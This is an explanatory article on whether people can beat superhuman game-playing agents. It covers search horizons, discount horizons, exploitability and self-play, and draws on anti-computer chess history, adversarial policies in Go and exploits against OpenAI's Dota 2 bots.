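# Can people beat superhuman game-playing agents with strategies the agents fail to foresee?

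## What a game-playing agent can and cannot foresee

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses moves or actions in a game. Such agents have beaten leading human players at chess, Go, poker and several video games, and the strongest win almost every game they play against people. A few have still lost, sometimes repeatedly, to opponents who found a way of playing that the agent handled badly. The popular explanation is that agents plan only a short way ahead, so a trap that develops slowly enough will catch them. The main alternative is that agents misjudge situations they rarely encountered in training, however far ahead they look. Telling the two explanations apart requires some knowledge of how these programs choose moves.

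### How an agent chooses a move

Most modern agents are built around a neural network, a large mathematical function whose parameters are adjusted during training. Its main output is the policy, a rule for choosing the next action from what the agent observes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, an agent that plays by policy alone. Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five each defend a base. OpenAI Five's network, which has roughly 159 million parameters, takes in the current observation between seven and eight times a second and returns a probability for each available action. The program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. It doesn't try out possible continuations before acting, so any foresight it has is in the network's parameters.

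The network usually has another output, the value estimate, which predicts how the game will end from the present position. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses both. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a network that takes a position and returns a set of move probabilities and a single number for the expected result.

AlphaZero then adds tree search. From the current position, the program follows one possible continuation, move by move, until it reaches a position it has not examined yet. The network estimates the value of that position, and the program averages the estimate into its running score for every move on the path. The program then follows another continuation, favoring moves that have scored well so far, moves the policy rates as likely, and moves the search has barely tried. After a set number of rounds, it generally plays the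 move it has examined most. In Go, programmers measure this effort in visits, the number of positions the program examines before each move.

The search has to be selective because the number of possible lines grows quickly. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a Go position about 250, so examining every line four moves deep would take about 1.5 million positions in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. The search may never examine a move to which the policy gives a very low probability. The value estimates matter even more. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that search yields a better policy as long as the value estimates it relies on are accurate enough.

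The agent learns to produce both outputs through self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. AlphaZero began with random parameters and used search to choose its moves. After each batch of games, training shifted the policy towards the moves that the search had preferred and the value estimate towards the actual results. The improved network then played the next batch. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the champion chess program, after four hours of this training. The method needs no human games, but the agent learns only from positions that its copies reach against each other. Developers usually release a frozen agent, one that does not learn between games, so a trick that beats it keeps working in later games.

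### Three ways to miss what is coming

A program foresees a loss if its search reaches the loss or its network's output already reflects the danger. Both can fail together in three fairly distinct ways, and each suggests a different remedy.

An agent may miss a threat because its search stops too early. Every program looks ahead a limited number of moves, called its search horizon, and then relies on an estimate of the position. It will miss a disaster one move past the horizon unless the estimate reflects the danger. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect. If this caused the mistake, more search should fix it fairly abruptly, because the program will avoid the losing line once its search extends past the decisive move.

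Agents for long video games learn from a stream of rewards, and designers usually discount later rewards, giving them less weight than earlier ones. If the discounting was heavy, distant rewards may have counted so little in training that the agent never had a reason to avoid a slow trap. The remedy is to retrain it with a longer discount horizon, the stretch of future game time over which rewards carry real weight. AlphaZero and its relatives mostly avoid this problem because they learn to estimate value from the final result of the game, which counts the same whether it is ten moves away or two hundred.

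An agent may also face a situation unlike anything in training. Its value estimates generalise from the positions of self-play, and they can fail in out-of-distribution play, which leads to situations the agent rarely or never met. The estimate is then wrong at whatever depth the search stops. If this explanation is right, only training on such situations reliably fixes the problem. OpenAI Five's developers deliberately varied its training games to reduce this risk. They perturbed the heroes' starting strength, gold and speed, drew the teams at random and shuffled the items that heroes bought, because they thought an agent must meet a wide variety of situations to cope with the variety of human strategies.

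*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) documents a misjudgement of this sort. The team trained their own copy of AlphaZero to play Go, then trained an opponent solely to beat it. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The opponent did not pass until the board was nearly full, and at that point AlphaZero passed and lost, having predicted a win until the end. Its policy gave passing such a low probability that the search considered the move only at the very end. The network then rated the resulting position at 1.0, a certain win. In one instance, further search lowered the estimate to 0.23, which is close to the truth, but the first estimate had already drawn so many visits to the move that the program played it anyway. Timbers and colleagues guess that AlphaZero had met boards like these only at the start of its training and had since forgotten what it learned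 from them. The loss is partly an artefact of computer scoring, since human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the game. It still shows that a confident wrong estimate can outweigh correct information the search has already found.

The case also shows that search and estimation cannot be cleanly separated. A search that ran to the end of every line of play would need no estimates, so more search should help a little even when the estimate is at fault. When Timbers and colleagues gave AlphaZero more search, their opponent took much longer to find a way to win, though it always found one. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern for a different attack on a far stronger Go program. So improvement after more search does little by itself to show that too little search caused the failure. The test is whether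 the failure disappears once the search covers a few more moves or persists through enormous increases.

### What the discount horizon limits

Discounting works through a factor γ (gamma), set slightly below 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γ^k of its face value. Berner and colleagues turn γ into a length of game time:

H = T / (1 − γ)

Here T is the game time that passes in one step and H is the discount horizon. The formula comes from adding up the weights, since 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ) and each step lasts T seconds. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, because the weight of a reward falls smoothly with its distance. A reward t seconds away has weight γ^(t/T), which is very nearly exp(−t/H) when γ is close to 1.

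In OpenAI Five, each step lasts 0.133 seconds, so a horizon H of 180 seconds gives a discount factor γ of about 0.9993. A reward ten minutes away is about 4,500 steps ahead and has exp(−600/180), or 3.6%, of the weight of an immediate reward. If H rises to 720 seconds, that reward's weight rises to exp(−600/720), or about 43%.

Those percentages show why the idea of a patient trap is attractive. Suppose an opponent offers the agent a gain worth 1 now that leads to a loss ten minutes later. An agent that perfectly maximised discounted reward with a 180-second horizon would accept unless the loss exceeded 28. With a 720-second horizon, it would refuse if the loss exceeded 2.3. In the opening seconds of a 45-minute match, an agent with the 180-second horizon would give the reward for final victory a weight of about three ten-millionths.

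OpenAI Five learned to win all the same, and one reason is that victory was only a small part of what it learned from. Its designers wrote a table of intermediate rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 |
| Destroying an outermost defensive tower | 2.25 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 |
| Death of one's own hero | −1 |

Towers fall and gold accumulates long before the game ends, so an action that helps to win the game half an hour later often earns reward within a minute or two. The designers also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's own, so an enemy who gains gold lowers the agent's reward at once, even if the enemy spends it much later. The agent could still miss a trap that doesn't affect gold, health or buildings until it is sprung.

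The agent can learn without the intermediate rewards, though far more slowly. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded only the final result and extended the horizon to an hour. The agent still reached a skill rating of 155, compared with roughly 100 for a bot with hand-written rules, on a scale where a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. It played the opening less well than agents trained with the full table of rewards, but fought in a coordinated way towards the end.

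Learned estimates can also provide information about distant results. OpenAI Five trained on 30-second segments, nearly all of which ended with the game undecided, but Berner and colleagues taught the network to predict the winner. The target for a game's last segment was the true result, and the target for each earlier segment was the network's own prediction at the end of that segment. Over many games, information about who won passed back through the segments without discounting, and the predictions became reasonably accurate. The team used them to study the agent and to pick heroes before a match, but let them influence the rest of the network only very weakly. The predictions show that training on short segments can convey long-range information, but it is unclear how much of that information OpenAI Five used to choose its actions.

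A discount horizon sets what training optimises, but the agent's behaviour in play can serve ends well beyond that horizon. A short horizon can still weaken the agent's play. OpenAI's agent won more often after further training with longer horizons of six to twelve minutes.

### How much a perfect opponent could gain

Game theorists use a measure called exploitability to determine whether an agent can be beaten at all, whatever the reason. Exploitability is how much the best possible opponent gains against a policy beyond the fair value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the fair value is 0 because neither player has an advantage.

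A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins every round. If the player instead chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper is still the best reply. It wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. Choosing all three at random with equal probability reduces exploitability to zero. This is the equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, where each side gains exactly what the other loses, even an opponent who knows an equilibrium strategy in full cannot exploit it.

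An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it may not exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, which only breaks even on average against a player who always chooses rock. Results between two particular players can therefore mislead in both directions. Timbers and colleagues measured this effect in Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, using an agent trained with a standard learning algorithm. The agent lost 0.72 units a game to a near-equilibrium strategy, but would have lost about 2.39 to the best possible opponent. A player acting at random would have lost about 2.37 to its own best opponent, so on this measure training had made the agent no safer than random play.

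Exact figures like these exist only for small games, because calculating them requires going through the whole tree of possible play. Go has on the order of 10^170 positions. For larger games, researchers train an opponent against the frozen agent and measure how much the opponent wins. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies this method to Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In the three-player version of the game, the trained opponents won about 1.0 unit a round against an early Solly and about 0.25 against later versions. Researchers call such an opponent an adversarial policy if it aims only to beat one particular agent with legal moves, whether or not it plays the game well in general. They call its target the victim.

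A trained opponent's win rate is only a lower bound on how often an agent can be beaten, because a better opponent might win more. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe. In chess, Timbers and colleagues could beat an early version of their AlphaZero, but no version with at least twice as much training. They suspect that their attacker, which began by playing at random, never won a game against the stronger versions and so had nothing to learn from.

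In chess, exploitability can also fail to distinguish strong programs from weak ones. A strong program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. For games like chess and Go, it is more useful to ask how hard the winning line is for a person or a cluster of computers to find.

### Why self-play can go round in circles

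In self-play, an agent with a weakness meets a copy that exploits it, and the next version learns to close the gap. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that relying on this process to remove weaknesses assumes that a version that beats its predecessor also beats everything its predecessor could beat. Games where this assumption holds are called transitive. In a transitive game, one can give every player a rating and predict results from the difference between ratings. The Elo ratings of chess players rest on this idea.

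The assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. If the current agent always plays rock, training against it produces one that always plays paper. Training against paper produces scissors, and training against scissors produces rock again. Each version wins every game against the one before, but after three rounds the agent is back where it began. Circular relations like this are called non-transitive. Few real games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game of the symmetric zero-sum type they study can be split mathematically into a cyclic part and a transitive part, which is the only part that ratings describe.

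How much the cyclic part matters depends on the game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything, such as chess and Go, but can cycle in games with hidden information, such as poker, and produce policies that are easy to exploit. But as Wang and colleagues observe, the proofs concern idealised versions of self-play, and a real training run covers a tiny fraction of the positions in Go. OpenAI Five's developers had it play 20% of its training games against older versions of itself so that it would still be able to beat them. This helps protect an agent against strategies it once used, but does little against a strategy that no version ever tried.

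This is also why beating strong opponents on average puts no limit on how badly an agent can do in the worst case. Imagine an agent that beats 999 out of 1,000 styles of play and always loses to the other one. It wins 99.9% of its games against opponents who pick a style at random. But exploitability depends on the single worst style, and an opponent who knows that style can use it in every game and, if the agent is frozen, always win.

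There is a serious argument that such gaps should close as agents improve. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains cycles of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. But the paper places these cycles among mediocre strategies and proposes that cycles thin out towards the highest level of skill. A game's strategies would then form a shape like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at the tip. The paper found this shape in all nine games it examined. If the shape held for trained agents, a program far above human level should rarely lose to any strategy that weak players can beat.

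Wang and colleagues report that their adversarial policy beats the Go program KataGo, human amateurs beat the adversarial policy, and KataGo beats human professionals. This circle does not fit easily with the spinning top, though the spinning top may still describe Go if KataGo sits lower on it than its record against people suggests. Czarnecki and colleagues allow for something similar. They warn that training can produce agents that defeat the opponents they trained against but remain highly exploitable, and they cite the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five.

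## Chess engines and the horizon effect

Chess provides the plainest examples of agents losing because their search stopped too early. From the 1970s to the 2000s, chess engines looked ahead a roughly fixed number of half-moves (turns by one side). In the early 1970s the best programs searched about five half-moves deep. An engine followed the possible sequences to its set depth and scored the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a formula that programmers wrote by hand. The formula counted the pieces and adjusted the total for factors such as control of the centre and the safety of the king. The engine then worked back from these scores, assuming each side would always pick its best move, and played the move with the highest score.

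### A loss pushed past the horizon

Hans Berliner named the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). His thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), illustrates it with a program that searches three half-moves ahead. A black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then traps it by pushing a second pawn from c5 to c4. The program detects this much, because the loss of the bishop shows up as soon as the three half-moves end.

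The program therefore tries other first moves and finds a pawn advance to e5, which attacks Black's knight on f6. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and material stays level. Black does better to capture the pawn on e5, and White then retreats the bishop to b3. The trap still works, but the search ends one move before Black can spring it. The program counts White as having lost a pawn and kept the bishop, so it plays e5.

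On the next turn White's bishop is still doomed, and the program finds another way to delay the loss. It gives up a rook for Black's bishop on d7, Black's knight recaptures, and White's bishop again reaches b3 just as the search stops. Berliner had seen programs delay like this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

He called this the negative horizon effect. In the positive horizon effect, a program takes a gain too early because a better version of it lies past the search horizon. In one of his examples, White can make two bishop moves and then force a pawn through to become a queen. A program that searches only three half-moves ahead pushes the pawn at once, and Black gives up a knight to stop it.

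One of programmers' two main fixes was quiescence search, which continues past the normal depth, usually through captures only, until the position is quiet enough to score. Without it, an engine might count the pieces as level when one side is about to take the other's queen. But the program in Berliner's example already used quiescence search and still failed, because the trapping move, c5 to c4, is not a capture.

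The other repair was the search extension, which follows selected lines further. Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program searched any new best line two half-moves deeper, enough to show that the bishop was still lost. Many later engines also extended the search after a check, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Berliner objected that two extra half-moves reveal a threat that takes one move to carry out but not one that takes two. He concluded that "merely shifting the horizon" could not solve the problem.

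People soon learned to provoke the error. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, a translation of an article he wrote in 1983, describes how he drew a lost endgame against a commercial chess computer. He could have captured a knight in the corner, but the computer would then have won by marching its king up to support its pawns. He moved his king one square away instead. The same march would still have won, but the computer's search now showed the knight being lost along the way. The computer gave up a pawn to push that loss beyond the depth of its search, and a little later gave up another. Friedel then went back, captured the knight and drew the game.

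This deliberate deception depended on a very short search. In a similar position, 1980s programs threw away four pawns to save a rook they should have given up. Friedel found that a modern engine wins that position even with a thousandth of a second per move. A faster machine could also stop searching slightly too soon. In the forum post *24 February 1993*, JBNielsen recounts a rapid game in which Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, went from a good position to a losing one against the Danish player Svend Hamann. Later analysis showed that Deep Blue would have avoided the bad moves with a few more seconds of search.

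### Closed positions and slow plans

Strong players looked for weaknesses that an engine could not overcome by searching for a few more seconds. They aimed for closed positions, in which the pawns lock together and leave few captures. Quiescence search helps little in these positions, and a plan may take twenty moves to show any result. Berliner estimated that searching ten half-moves ahead instead of five multiplied the number of possible lines by about a thousand. At that rate, searching another twenty full moves ahead would take 10^24 times as much work. Later engines discarded bad lines more efficiently, so the figure is too high for them, but no plausible increase in speed would have let them search that far.

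Players also left known openings early to force engines to rely on their own evaluation instead of a stored library of first moves, but this worked less well. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, tried it against Deep Blue in 1997 and lost the match. He later complained that the unfamiliar openings had also taken him away from his own style.

Kasparov's best game of this kind came in November 2003 against X3D Fritz, a commercial engine. He had lost game two of their match, although he got the closed position he wanted there too, according to ChessBase's *X3D Fritz wins game two after Kasparov blackout*. In game three he pushed a pawn to c5 on his sixth move and closed the queenside, the half of the board away from where the kings usually castle. Fritz itself closed the centre with a pawn move to e4 on move 10. Two moves later Kasparov had a chain of pawns from e3 to b6, deep in Black's half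 of the board.

Fritz then set a trap by putting a bishop where a pawn could take it, a capture that would have cost Kasparov his queen. He ignored the bishop, and Fritz moved it back on the next turn. On move 16 Kasparov captured a pawn on a5. He then walked his king to safety behind his pawns and brought his pieces to the queenside one by one, while Fritz moved its queen and minor pieces about with no evident plan. Kasparov broke through around move 43, and Fritz's operators resigned two moves later. According to ChessBase, Fritz still evaluated its position as only about a pawn and a half worse.

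Black's only real plan was to advance the kingside pawns. Karsten Mueller, who annotated the game, recommended pushing the f-pawn at several points, but Fritz never moved it. The Washington Times (2003) compared the game with one from 1948 in which Paul Keres, playing Black against Samuel Reshevsky, reached nearly the same position. Keres immediately began advancing a pawn on the kingside and eventually won.

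Keres could not have calculated the whole game either, but he knew which plan suited the position. Fritz's evaluation formula had no adequate substitute for that knowledge. Mueller wondered whether Fritz's programmers had discouraged it from moving the pawns in front of its king. Fritz searched too few moves ahead to find the plan by calculation, but a better formula could have led it to the plan at the same search depth. The popular explanation is only partly right about this game, even though Fritz was the sort of engine it describes.

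### Nakamura's blocked position

A fortress is a defensive set-up that the side with less material can hold indefinitely. An engine that mainly counts pieces will evaluate its position against a fortress as winning. The draw comes only through the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. That can be a hundred half-moves away, far past any engine's horizon.

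In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura used this to beat Rybka, then the top engine, in a game where each side had three minutes for all its moves. Copeland, in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, describes how Nakamura deliberately opened with a poor defence and let Rybka gain space until the pawns had completely blocked the board. He then offered each of his rooks for a less valuable piece. Rybka accepted because a rook is normally worth more than a bishop or knight, but rooks need open lines and this position had none.

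Rybka now evaluated its position as much better but could make no progress. When a draw under the fifty-move rule was near, it pushed a pawn to avoid it, which opened the position in Nakamura's favour. Very short of time, it then missed a chance to build a fortress of its own. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops for amusement and checkmated Rybka after 271 moves.

Three minutes for 271 moves is about two-thirds of a second per move, so the game is weak evidence of how Rybka would have played with time to search. It is better evidence of a flaw in Rybka's evaluation, which was wrong about the blocked position from the moment Rybka took the first rook. Because Rybka wrongly scored itself as ahead, it rated a draw below a bad pawn move. Copeland also recalls, with some caution about his memory, that strong players found such plans by trial and error because the engine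 made the same strategic mistakes game after game. Mackenzie (2008), in *More on computers and humans*, relays a reader's report that Nakamura was regularly giving up pieces to set up blockades at even faster speeds and drawing against a higher-rated computer under the fifty-move rule.

The idea could also work in slower games if the engine played with a handicap. That same year, the grandmaster Vadim Milov played a match against Rybka in which the engine started some games without one of its pawns. ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka handicap match* reports that in one of these games the position closed early, and Milov built an attack on the king while Rybka made delaying moves until it was too late for counterplay. In the two games without a handicap, Rybka won one and drew the other.

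### How the method lost its force

By then people were no longer winning on level terms. The main matches under ordinary tournament conditions went as follows, with a point for a win and half a point for a draw:

| Year | Human side | Engine side | Score (human first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 4–2 |
| 1997 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2½–3½ |
| 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
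| 2003 | Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| 2005 | Michael Adams | Hydra | ½–5½ |
| 2005 | Three former world champions | Hydra, Junior and Fritz | 4–8 |
| 2006 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

The three former champions who played engines in 2005 won one game out of twelve. Ruslan Ponomariov's win against Fritz on 21 November is the last known win by a person against a top engine under normal tournament conditions. A year later Kramnik, then world champion, steered the first five games of his match against Deep Fritz into slow positional play. He drew four and lost the other by overlooking a checkmate in one move. Needing a win in the last game, he switched to a more aggressive opening and lost badly. Kramnik could still draw against Deep Fritz with the anti-computer style but couldn't win with it.

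Faster hardware explains only part of the change. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second in 1997, and Deep Fritz about eight million in 2006. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, running on a phone, won a strong tournament with nine wins and a draw while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, less than a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. The later programs were better at choosing which lines to follow and at judging the positions they reached.

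### Evaluations learned from games

All the engines in those matches used evaluations written by people, but engines later began to learn them. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, evaluates positions with a large neural network trained on self-play. Stockfish began replacing its hand-written formula with a small, fast network in 2020. The two engines balance search and evaluation differently. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes Leela's evaluation as slow but very strong and Stockfish's as faster and less precise. In its tests, Stockfish with the learned network had to examine about 81,000 positions to match the Leela set-up it was compared with.

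A network can learn that a locked position favours one side without anyone writing a rule for it, and this ability removed much of the weakness Kasparov had exploited. Fortresses have proved harder for engines, and *Diversifying AI* (2023) includes several in a collection of positions that engines find difficult. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game between engines in which Leela, in a lost position, built a fortress and drew. Stockfish scored the position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than a hundred moves. A score of +3 normally means a better than 99% chance of winning.

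An error that persists after an engine has searched 11 billion positions is very different from Deep Blue's mistake in 1993. Searching further would help only if the search reached the fifty-move draw, so in practice the engine's evaluation has to improve. The error also doesn't give people an easy way to win. A fortress lets a losing player draw, and that player wins only if the engine ruins its own position to avoid the draw, as Rybka did.

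### Playing Leela with extra pieces

Contests between people and the best engines now usually start with the engine short of material. Leela's developers trained a network for these odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the network started without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and still won 14 games, drew two and lost two. The players had fifteen minutes each, plus ten seconds per move. More thinking time helps the human. According to a message quoted in Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), the grandmaster Joel Benjamin led Leela 4–3 in January 2025 at the same odds in classical chess, the slowest standard form, with one game left.

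In November 2025 a club in Jerusalem tested a larger handicap, with Leela starting without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 of the 31 classical games, drew eight and lost five. The human players had an average rating of 2166, well above an ordinary club player, and had 90 minutes each while Leela moved at blitz speed. The five who won simplified into winning endgames, and each scored at least 97% for move accuracy. The bots' operator estimates that an even match at rook odds would need an opponent rated about 2400, the level of an international master.

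Leela had an even larger handicap in a public blitz challenge that ended in March 2026, where it gave up its queen for a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, finished ahead of Leela, by 20 to 14. The figures come from the operator, who expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with each minute added to the clock.

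Human wins in odds games are poor evidence of a blind spot, because the human starts with a winning position and only has to keep it. A contributor to the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) describes the Leela bot as tuned to choose the trickiest move and to avoid exchanging pieces. It does not play the moves that would be best against a perfect opponent, because those would lose slowly.

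In the queen-for-knight games, Leela often steered towards closed positions, where its opponents could not see how to make progress without giving back material. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average. Closed positions, which people once used against engines, now favour the engine, at least when the person has to force a win. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a player on the chess site Lichess also finds that the knight-odds bot does well in openings that stay closed, and describes beating it with a 250-year-old gambit.

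## OpenAI's Dota 2 bots and the players who beat them

Between 2017 and 2019, OpenAI built agents for the video game Dota 2 and let thousands of people play against them. Chess engines choose their moves by searching ahead, and some of their defeats came from a search that stopped too early. OpenAI's agents did no search, so their defeats had to come from flaws in what their networks had learned or in the few rules that the developers wrote by hand.

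In Dota 2, two teams of five have bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities and spends gold earned during the game on items that make the hero stronger. Three paths called lanes, lined with defensive towers, connect the bases. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march down the lanes in waves and attack any enemy they meet. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the opposing base. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game usually takes about 45 minutes.

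### The one-on-one bot of 2017

OpenAI began with a smaller version of the game, also played in some tournaments, in which two heroes fight in a single lane. A player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or by destroying the first enemy tower. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes how quickly the bot improved through self-play. On 8 July 2017 it barely won its first game against a semi-professional tester. By 10 August it had beaten two of the world's best players, Arteezy (10–0) and Sumail (6–0). Sumail, the leading one-on-one specialist, called the bot unbeatable.

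OpenAI also set the bot up at The International, the game's annual world championship, and invited people to beat it any way they liked. Players found three kinds of exploit over more than 1,000 games. OpenAI's account doesn't include how many games the humans won, so it is unclear how reliably each exploit worked.

In an exploit called creep pulling, the player walks past the bot's outer defences to the stretch between its second and third towers, where the bot's creeps enter the lane. The new creeps chase the player's hero instead of marching to the front. The player leads them away and returns for the next wave, until dozens of creeps are following the hero around the map. Meanwhile, the player's own creeps meet little resistance in the lane and wear down the bot's tower until it falls.

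The other two exploits relied on an early kill. In one, the player bought two items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, that made the hero much faster than the bot's at the start of the game. This speed let the player get an early kill, but the player then had to use that lead to get a second. In the other, the player killed the bot almost at once by landing three to five razes, a damage spell that needs careful aim, in a short time. OpenAI notes that this took a lot of skill, and that several players in the top few per cent managed it.

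OpenAI attributes the exploits to situations very different from any the bot had seen. A bot that trains only against copies of itself would seldom meet an opponent who ignores the fight and collects a crowd of hostile creeps. A limit on long-range planning can't explain a death in the opening minutes. It doesn't explain creep pulling well either, since the tower loses health gradually and the bot has plenty of time to respond.

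Strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the bot. A player known as SirActionSlacks tried to distract it with a rush of couriers, the units that carry items from the shop to a hero, but this failed. An odd action helps only if it leads the bot into a mistake that gives up a kill or a tower, and the couriers evidently did not.

### Randomised training as a repair

The professional player Pajkatt had exposed a similar fault a few days earlier, on the Monday of the championship week. He bought a magic wand, an item that can restore health, much earlier than usual, then lured the bot into a fight and survived by using the wand and other healing items. OpenAI's developers considered the bot generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against anyone with an early wand. The bot misjudged a fight that was already under way, so looking further ahead in the game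 would not have helped.

The developers had restricted training to a few dozen item purchases, and they added Pajkatt's purchases to the list. They thought a similar change would fix the three exploits from the public event. But developers can make such a fix only after someone reveals a weakness, and it covers only that weakness. OpenAI conceded in its post that the full five-player game would need a system that could handle "totally weird and wacky situations" it had never seen.

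A broader fix was to randomise the training games. OpenAI (2018) reports that its first agent, in March 2017, beat other bots but did badly against people. After the developers started varying the health, speed and starting level of the units in training, the agent began to beat people as well. Later, one test player was consistently beating the one-on-one bot, but started to lose after the developers increased the randomisation.

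This is fairly good evidence that the bot had misjudged unfamiliar situations. OpenAI mentions no change to the discount horizon in either case, and varied experience was enough to remove the tester's advantage. The evidence is informal, because OpenAI gives no win rates and the bot presumably improved in other ways at the same time.

Randomisation also helps an agent discover useful behaviour. Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, easily killed OpenAI's agents early in training, and they learned to avoid it permanently. Berner and colleagues therefore randomised Roshan's health, sometimes setting it close to zero, so that the agents could learn that killing it was worthwhile. But someone has to choose what to vary, and changing a monster's health or a hero's speed does not produce an opponent with a completely different plan.

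Self-play could produce some deceptions without help. Two days after Pajkatt's win, the developers noticed that a new version of the bot lost a lot of health to the first wave of creeps. They thought they might have to discard it, then found that it was baiting copies of itself into attacking too aggressively. With further self-play, the bot learned to counter the trick. An agent can thus learn to use a deception and to counter it if its copies happen to try it during training.

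### How far ahead OpenAI Five was trained to look

OpenAI's next agent, OpenAI Five, played the team game. Each of its five heroes had its own copy of the same network. The networks learned through self-play, without imitating recorded human games. The developers used hand-written rules instead of the networks to buy items and direct the courier.

Many researchers had thought that such a long game would require a new kind of algorithm. Irpan (2018), a researcher outside the project, wrote that the long time horizon had seemed too hard for PPO alone, the standard training algorithm that OpenAI used. OpenAI's researchers had also expected to need a fundamental advance, but they found that much more training was enough.

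They also gave distant rewards far more weight than usual. In its June 2018 post, OpenAI reports raising the discount factor during training from 0.998 to 0.9997. This increased the half-life, the delay at which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one, from 46 seconds to five minutes. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO was half a second. The discount horizon H, defined earlier as T/(1 − γ), is about 1.44 times the half-life, so it rose from about 67 seconds to about 444.

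OpenAI saw signs of long-range planning in Five's play. Five repeatedly gave up its own safest lane to control its opponents' safest lane, and it grouped its heroes to attack towers instead of collecting gold. These choices are weaker evidence than they seem, because Five could have learned them from the intermediate rewards for destroying towers, without looking ahead to the end of the game.

Berner and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon more directly. They took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and resumed its training with several different horizons. One version kept the 180-second horizon, which let them separate the effect of a longer horizon from the effect of extra practice. The win rate against the original agent rose with the horizon up to the longest settings they tried (between six and twelve minutes), but the gains diminished.

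So the shorter horizon had limited the agent's performance, and training could make use of rewards that arrived many minutes later. The experiment is less informative about human exploits, because every version played against an earlier form of the same agent, which had similar habits and set no deliberate traps. A longer horizon could raise the win rate in those games without fixing a weakness that people could exploit. The diminishing returns suggest that a horizon beyond twelve minutes would have added little to the agent's general strength.

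Results from a later agent, Rerun, support the same conclusion. The final OpenAI Five had a horizon of 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. After retiring it, the team trained Rerun from scratch with a horizon that never exceeded 360 seconds, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final Five. Berner and colleagues say the increase from 360 to 840 seconds proved unimportant. Rerun had the advantage of training on a single version of the game, while the original had to adapt to repeated changes, but its results show that a 14-minute horizon was not necessary for play at that level.

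### Losing the long games in 2018

OpenAI Five's results against strong teams fall into two periods. The table uses match records from Berner and colleagues, with game lengths rounded to the nearest minute.

| Date | Opponent | Games won by Five | Games lost by Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 22 and 25 min | 36 min |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 17 min | 39 and 49 min |
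| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | none | 46 and 52 min |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 32, 48 and 49 min | none |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 24, 25, 26 and 28 min | none |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 17, 28 and 32 min | none |
| April 2019 | OG | 21 and 38 min | none |

In August 2018, OpenAI Five won only games that ended within 25 minutes and lost every game that lasted longer than 35. This may suggest that it couldn't plan for the late game, although two of the matches need closer examination.

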